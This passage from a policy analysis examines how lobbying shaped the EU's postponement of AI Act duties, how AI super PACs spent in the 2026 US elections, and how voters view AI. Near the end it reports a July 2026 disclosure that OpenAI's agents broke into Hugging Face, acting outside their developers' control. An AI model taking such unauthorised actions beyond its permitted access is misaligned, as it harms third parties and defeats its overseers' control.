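| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
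| National sandboxes for testing AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The delay mostly affects companies that sell or use AI for particular tasks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still have to meet the duties for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act most like a US frontier-AI bill. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over these companies, including sole charge of most AI systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance.

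The postponement can affect high-risk systems even after the new deadlines pass. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Hiring software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to put such systems on the market.

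### What the lobbies asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares lobbying documents with the Commission's proposal. The two campaign groups quote the documents, so readers can check what lobbyists requested. They published the analysis in January 2026, before lawmakers changed the proposal, and only the enacted law shows which requests remained.

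| Subject | Lobby's request | Commission's proposal | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | DigitalEurope, a trade association: delay until at least 12 months after technical standards are published | Delay | Delay to fixed dates |
| Public register of systems that companies have judged not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope: abolish registration; Dot Europe, another association: exempt these systems | Exempt these systems | Registration stays, with less information required |
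| Use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: allow it for all AI systems and models | Allow it where "necessary" | Allowed where "strictly necessary", with safeguards |
| The whole Act | Meta: pause implementation and enforcement | No general pause | No general pause |

The registration rule stems from the exemption that OpenAI had sought in 2022, which lets companies decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk field poses no significant risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the Act required companies to register such systems in exchange for that freedom. If the Commission's proposal had passed unchanged, companies could have kept using the exemption without publicly registering the systems it covered.

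Parliament and Council restored the registration requirement in a simpler form. The law describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Campaigners had criticised the deletion, as had the EU's data-protection authorities in a joint opinion in January 2026, and legislators may have given more weight to these official advisers. The campaigners can fairly count the outcome as a success, but it is unclear how much they contributed to it.

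The industry did not get everything it wanted on the delay either. DigitalEurope wanted the duties to start at least a year after the standards were published, with no deadline until then. If standards for hiring software appeared in June 2028, the duties would start in June 2029 at the earliest. Under the enacted law, they start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Companies get at least as much time as DigitalEurope requested only if the standards are ready by 2 December 2026.

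Other changes weakened the Act. It originally required companies to make sure their staff understood AI well enough. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. This is still stricter than the Commission's proposal, which would have left it to governments to encourage such measures.

Machinery makers gained more during the negotiations. The law moves AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements under the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The title of the Commission's proposal did not list the machinery law among the laws to be amended, which suggests that Parliament and Council added the change later. If the new requirements are weaker than the old ones, manufacturers will have won a concession that appeared in neither the Commission's draft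 nor the campaigners' analysis of it.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the negotiators' table of 8 May, sets out side by side the Commission's proposal, the positions of Parliament and Council, and the draft agreement. Researchers could compare it with lobbyists' letters from the spring to see which institution first adopted each request.

### Two new bans

The omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

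The bans cover more than apps made for this purpose. A company that sells a general image generator breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. Suitable measures include training the model to refuse requests and filtering its output. Users break the law only if they use a system to create the prohibited material.

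Agence Europe links the ban on intimate images to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The bans probably also made the omnibus easier to pass. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council when it adopted the law, presented them alongside the benefits for business. A legislator who was uneasy about the delay could still vote for the package as a protection for women and children. That may be why so few members voted against it, though 174 abstained, which suggests the bans did not satisfy everyone.

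### Why the EU postponed its own law

The official explanation for the delay is that the EU was not ready. The high-risk duties are broad, and companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to learn how to meet them. According to the omnibus, neither those standards nor the national authorities that would supervise compliance were ready on time. Without the delay, companies would have faced fines for breaking requirements that had not yet been explained in technical detail.

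The pattern of delays supports this explanation. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had no finished standards. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had a code of practice by July 2025, although Meta and more than 40 European companies had asked it to. Lobbying alone does not easily explain the difference, since the companies that build general-purpose models have some of the largest lobbying budgets in Brussels.

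Late standards cannot explain everything in the omnibus, however. The Commission also proposed removing companies' duty to enter their systems in a public register, which they can do without a technical standard. The standards are also not wholly independent of lobbying, because company engineers sit on the committees that write them. A firm that wanted a delay could have slowed the work, though none of the published documents shows that one did.

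Competitiveness policy better explains why the Commission proposed more than a delay. In 2024, reports by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi raised concerns about Europe's economic performance. That November, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" to reduce burdens on businesses. The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages, including ones on agriculture, chemicals and defence, according to the Council of the EU. AI companies had little reason to lobby over farm rules, so some revision of digital law would probably have happened without their lobbying. They may still have influenced which digital rules the Commission chose to revise.

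The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) argues that lobbying shaped the Digital Omnibus, pointing out that seven of the eight changes traced by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl closely match industry positions. But only three of the eight concern the AI Act, and the two groups selected changes they considered harmful. A fair test would start from a full list of industry requests and count how many the Commission adopted. DigitalEurope's request to abolish all registration and Meta's request for a general pause would count as failures.

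Most of the quoted requests on the AI Act come from replies to a consultation on simplifying digital law, so the Commission had already decided to simplify something when it received them. The replies are therefore better evidence that companies influenced which provisions the Commission chose than that they persuaded it to reopen the Act. The July 2025 letter is more likely to have done that, because it came before the consultation and the Commission reversed its refusal within five months.

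Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also credit a year-long campaign by the Trump administration, but they offer little evidence of what US officials asked for or how the Commission responded. The result does not fit this explanation especially well, because US officials had objected to the code for general-purpose models, which mainly affects American companies, and the EU kept both the code and the duties behind it. US pressure may have made the Commission more willing to compromise elsewhere, particularly during the trade dispute between the two sides. Records of the trade talks would be the best source of evidence for a bargain.

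Some delay was likely even with much less lobbying, because the standards would still have been missing. Companies had a better chance of affecting the length of the delay and the changes that came with it. After the Commission made its proposal, legislators restored registration, set firm dates and added two bans, which is the best evidence that companies did not control the outcome.

### Stalling after enactment

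The delay to the EU AI Act shows that an enacted law can stall without being repealed, even while legislators say they still support its aims. None of the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois has stalled in this way, but Colorado postponed its broader AI act before replacing it.

The Act's long timetable made it easier to lobby for a delay. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, which left its opponents little time to seek a postponement. The AI Act gave companies two years to prepare for the first high-risk duties and made compliance depend on standards that did not yet exist. Opponents who had lost in 2024 could keep lobbying throughout that period, and they had a strong argument for postponement once the standards were late.

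Defenders of the status quo also have less of an advantage when the proposed change is a delay. Although companies needed the Parliament and the Council to change the Act, nobody had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so a postponement let businesses carry on as before. If legislators had failed to agree by August 2026, companies and national authorities would have had to adapt to rules that neither was ready for. The Act took more than three years to pass, while the omnibus took eight months.

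Companies can lobby for another delay before December 2027. Under the omnibus, the Commission is supposed to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid one. A second postponement would be weak evidence of lobbying power if the standards were late again, but if they were ready, the official explanation for the first delay would not be enough to explain the second.

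## Election spending and public opinion

In the United States, AI executives and investors can also use super PACs to influence who gets elected, whereas companies that wanted to change the EU's AI Act had to persuade officials already in office. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks, both with donors from leading AI companies.

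### The two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the co-founders of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A linked non-profit, Build American AI, runs campaigns on AI policy.

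Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Like its rival, it has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its non-profit, Public First Action, doesn't disclose its donors, but Anthropic has said it gave the group $20 million. Public First Action may use the gift only to educate the public about AI policy, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

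The restriction on Anthropic's gift does not necessarily limit election spending. If Public First Action would have spent $20 million on public education anyway, the gift frees the same amount of other donors' money for elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the non-profit moved nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter of 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats donors on both sides as part of one effort by a few AI companies and investors to buy influence. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from them to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors.

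The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both told CNBC that they favour some safeguards. Leading the Future wants a national framework, but its co-leader Josh Vlasto denied that it opposes state laws. He pointed to its support for the final, milder version of New York's RAISE Act. Public First has fought preemption, though Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. These statements suggest that both might accept a federal bill that displaced some state rules, if it were strict enough.

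Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a large reserve, attacked candidates who favoured regulation it disliked and supported friendly candidates in both parties. CNBC reports that Fairshake put $200 million into the 2024 elections and that a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, later became law. President Trump also supported the industry, so the bill's passage doesn't show how much the spending achieved.

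Meta has its own super PACs for state politics, including in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, put AI spending on state races at over $20 million by August, mostly from Meta and Google. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers started in June with money from tech workers, campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights and against industry-backed candidates.

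### Why the spending totals differ

News reports give very different totals for the same election, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $44 million | To the end of June 2026 | Both networks' spending on House and Senate candidates (CNBC) |
| $50.7 million | Primaries only | Both networks' spending on candidates (Sledge) |
| $79 million | Whole election | All AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate seats (Tech Influence Watch) |
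| At least $54 million and over $63 million | Whole election | Leading the Future's and Public First's overall totals, the second from Public First itself (NDTV Profit) |

The overall totals, from a syndicated article on NDTV Profit, add up to at least $117 million. That is $38 million more than the tracker found for all AI super PACs, so the totals must include more than spending on congressional candidates. For example, Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Public First may be counting its non-profit's advertising.

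Leading the Future probably spent more than Public First on direct support for congressional candidates, even though Public First reports the larger overall total. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which leaves about $23.3 million of Sledge's total for Public First. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

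Transfers between committees can also inflate the figures. Leading the Future's central committee paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, but Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* reports that $47 million of this went to other committees. Adding those committees' advertising bills to the $52.16 million would count much of the money twice. Leading the Future also announced early on that donors had committed $140 million, but the central committee had reported receiving only about $76 million by mid-October. Some of the rest may have gone to affiliated groups, and Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million.

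The spending is also hard to trace to its final recipients. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Nearly a third of all the AI money spent on congressional races went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of the law than the one Governor Hochul signed. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, although Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies that it spent about $13 million.

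Micah Lasher won the House primary on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million. More than $40 million in outside money made the race the most expensive House primary of the election.

It is doubtful that Leading the Future's attacks caused Bores's defeat. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash lifted him. Calvin had an interest in presenting the attacks as a failure. By Rogelberg's count, pro-safety groups also spent a total of $19 million supporting Bores, which could explain his rise without any backlash. Polls from before and after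 each wave of advertising would help separate the two effects.

Bores lost to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and said after winning that he would not take his cues from either company. But Leading the Future may have wanted mainly to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future signaled that it will target anyone who promotes AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First signaled that it will support such a politician. Legislators watching the race saw both signals, so the race may not have discouraged many of them from promoting regulation.

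The victory also cost Leading the Future money. NDTV Profit reports that after the Bores race, Brockman cancelled his second gift amid strong objections from OpenAI employees. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

### The November results

NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported, with two races undecided. Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost one of those races, in Mississippi, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*. The final number is therefore 41 or 42, a success rate of 85 to 88 percent. For Public First, NDTV Profit counted 10 winners out of 17, or 59 percent, and listed no undecided races.

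These rates depend heavily on whom the networks chose to support. Leading the Future spread its money widely, with much of it going to candidates in safe seats. Suppose that, without its help, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 98 percent chance of winning and the other eight each had a 30 percent chance. On average, about 42 would have won even if the advertisements had changed no votes.

A count of wins can also hide a few expensive defeats. White's *Election results*, an election-night page from Tech Influence Watch, covers super PAC spending in the primaries for 88 seats. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money was on the winning side. The page combines AI and cryptocurrency money, so the percentages don't describe the AI networks alone.

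Competitive races are a better test, because the money had more chance of changing the result there.

| Race | AI network spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from American Mission and an allied super PAC that supports data centres | Graham lost |
| Mississippi, Senate | Leading the Future supported Cindy Hyde-Smith (Republican) | Hyde-Smith lost |
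| Montana, 1st District | $590,428 from American Mission for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Over $500,000 from American Mission for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $259,574 from Think Big for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); $857,426 from Defending Our Values for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,485 from Defending Our Values for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

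Republicans lost five of these six races, whichever network supported them. In Florida, the Republican lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one. The national swing to the Democrats explains this pattern better than AI spending does. CBS News attributes the swing to an unpopular war in Iran and the cost of living, and says the winner in Mississippi campaigned on living costs and health care.

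The networks could have had more effect in primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates and a safe seat may be open. But a primary win doesn't necessarily mean that voters support the donors' policies. An American Mission advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican who won his primary in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI directly (Texas Tribune, 2026).

A few well-placed winners could also matter more to AI policy than dozens of others. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit calls an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both can now propose federal bills.

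### Whether the winners owe the donors anything

Politicians the networks supported have not always sided with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race, but he supported state AI regulation that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries in Congress, called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, emphasised innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the network's view.

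A politician's agreement with a group that supported her campaign is weak evidence that the group influenced her. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly won her primary in March with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First. She co-chairs the House Democratic commission on AI and wants federal transparency rules. But she already worked on AI policy, so Public First had reason to choose her. Comparing her later statements with those from before March would show whether her views had changed.

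Supporting safe incumbents makes more sense as a way to get meetings than as a way to change who wins, since a legislator who was certain to win may still take a donor's call. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman noted that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network could therefore lose every close race and still have enough allies in the Senate to block a bill it opposed.

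### Evidence that spending frightens legislators

Threats can also change legislation without changing who wins elections, as in the hypothetical case of the company that threatened ten committee chairs. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticises the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation, in a WIRED interview quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Her accusation is an opponent's view of the network's intent and doesn't establish that any lawmaker gave in.

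Recorded votes provide little evidence of how election spending affects AI bills. The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium a month before the super PAC Leading the Future started, and later preemption proposals did not get a floor vote of their own. California and New York still enacted their frontier-AI laws later in 2025, so fear of the super PAC evidently did not stop either law, though it could have made their sponsors more willing to compromise.

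Doug Fiefia of Utah is the closest to a documented case of deterrence. The withdrawal of his bill fits that explanation, but he remained publicly defiant for months and still won his election.

Fiefia, Bores and Lasher have all spoken about the pressure, but all three kept supporting regulation. A legislator who left an audit requirement out of a bill because of it would have little reason to tell a reporter. Researchers could instead compare legislators who face another election with those who are retiring and have nothing to fear from a super PAC. If only the first group became less willing to sponsor frontier-AI bills after August 2025, that would be good evidence of deterrence.

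Pro-regulation groups also use election spending as a threat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both candidates lost. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation. As with lobbying, the two sides' threats may largely offset each other.

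Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election and says it will spend again in 2028, so the threat of its spending remains. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. Whether they do depends on how much voters care about AI.

### What voters think

Voters clearly worry about AI, but the surveys disagree about how much it affects their votes.

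| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News poll, March 2026 | Voters | 57 percent believed AI's risks outweighed its benefits |
| Blue Rose Research, reported in June 2026 | More than 6,000 people | AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, after the largest rise of any issue |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | People who had voted | Two-thirds said AI would harm society more than it would help |
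| Same exit poll | People who had voted | 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice |

AI ranked 29th among issues in June, so it seems unlikely to have decided most people's votes in November. Some of the difference between the polls may reflect a real change in opinion over the summer, but their questions also differed. Blue Rose compared AI with other issues, so respondents who cared about it could still put prices and health care first. The exit poll apparently asked about AI and data centres together, and people can call many things a major factor. NDTV Profit's account of the exit poll gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording of the question about harm, so the rise from 57 percent to two-thirds is only a rough sign of growing concern.

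The combined question makes it especially hard to judge support for frontier-AI bills. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them. Opposition was strong by either count. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not stop data centres from being built, and somebody who dislikes a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about safety plans for advanced models.

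Campaigns also combined several technology issues. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection of children online. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler credit unease about data centres with helping Democrats in Texas and Ohio. Andrews's victory gives Congress another critic of the technology industry, but she may not vote for the FRONTIER Act.

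Lau and colleagues interpret the exit poll as an apparent mandate to address AI policy, but note that its form is unclear. David Shor, the Democratic analyst who runs Blue Rose, says voters in both parties support regulation. A useful survey for legislators would describe a bill's actual duties, such as yearly audits, give the main argument against them, and ask whether respondents would still support the bill if their own party opposed it. It would also ask about data centres separately.

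Lobbyists can take advantage of the confusion between the two subjects. A company could agree to pay more of its electricity costs, which would answer a common complaint about data centres, and still oppose outside audits. Safety groups can present anger about data centres as support for their bills.

### Whether the Hugging Face incident changed the mood

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face may instead explain politicians' growing interest in regulation. The incident gave voters and legislators a concrete example of AI systems acting outside their developers' control, without a lobbyist having to explain the risk. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (AP, 2026) mentions such unauthorised cyberattacks in its account of the new majority's plans.

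Much of the change had already happened before the Hugging Face break-in, however. In March, a majority of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The Bores primary and the release of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which included binding safety duties, both came in June. On 9 July, still before the break-in, CNBC reported the view of Carson, who wants more regulation, that Congress was producing more AI bills as concern grew about powerful new models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

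The incident is a more plausible explanation for the events of September, when House Democrats demanded a vote on AI safeguards and OpenAI called for mandatory rules. Even then, it may not have been the only cause, because the campaign against data centres was continuing, the election was close, and OpenAI had reported other problems with its agents.

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act shows that a bill's timing alone can mislead readers about what prompted it. The bill might not have covered the breach it seems to respond to, so he had probably drafted most of it beforehand. The breach may have drawn more attention to the bill without changing its text much.

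Repeating the same poll question every week from June to September would be a better test. A jump in concern within days of the disclosure would suggest that the incident caused it. A steady rise that began earlier, or a rise mainly in places where companies planned data centres, would suggest that something else was the main cause.

An incident can also add to the effect of lobbying, because legislators in a hurry are likely to choose from proposals that are already available. Tomorrow Together is starting a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI, and its programme chief, Maddie Kriger, told Riccardi that the group wants to be ready to act if worse incidents happen next year. Industry groups can prepare too, perhaps with a voluntary promise or a narrower bill.
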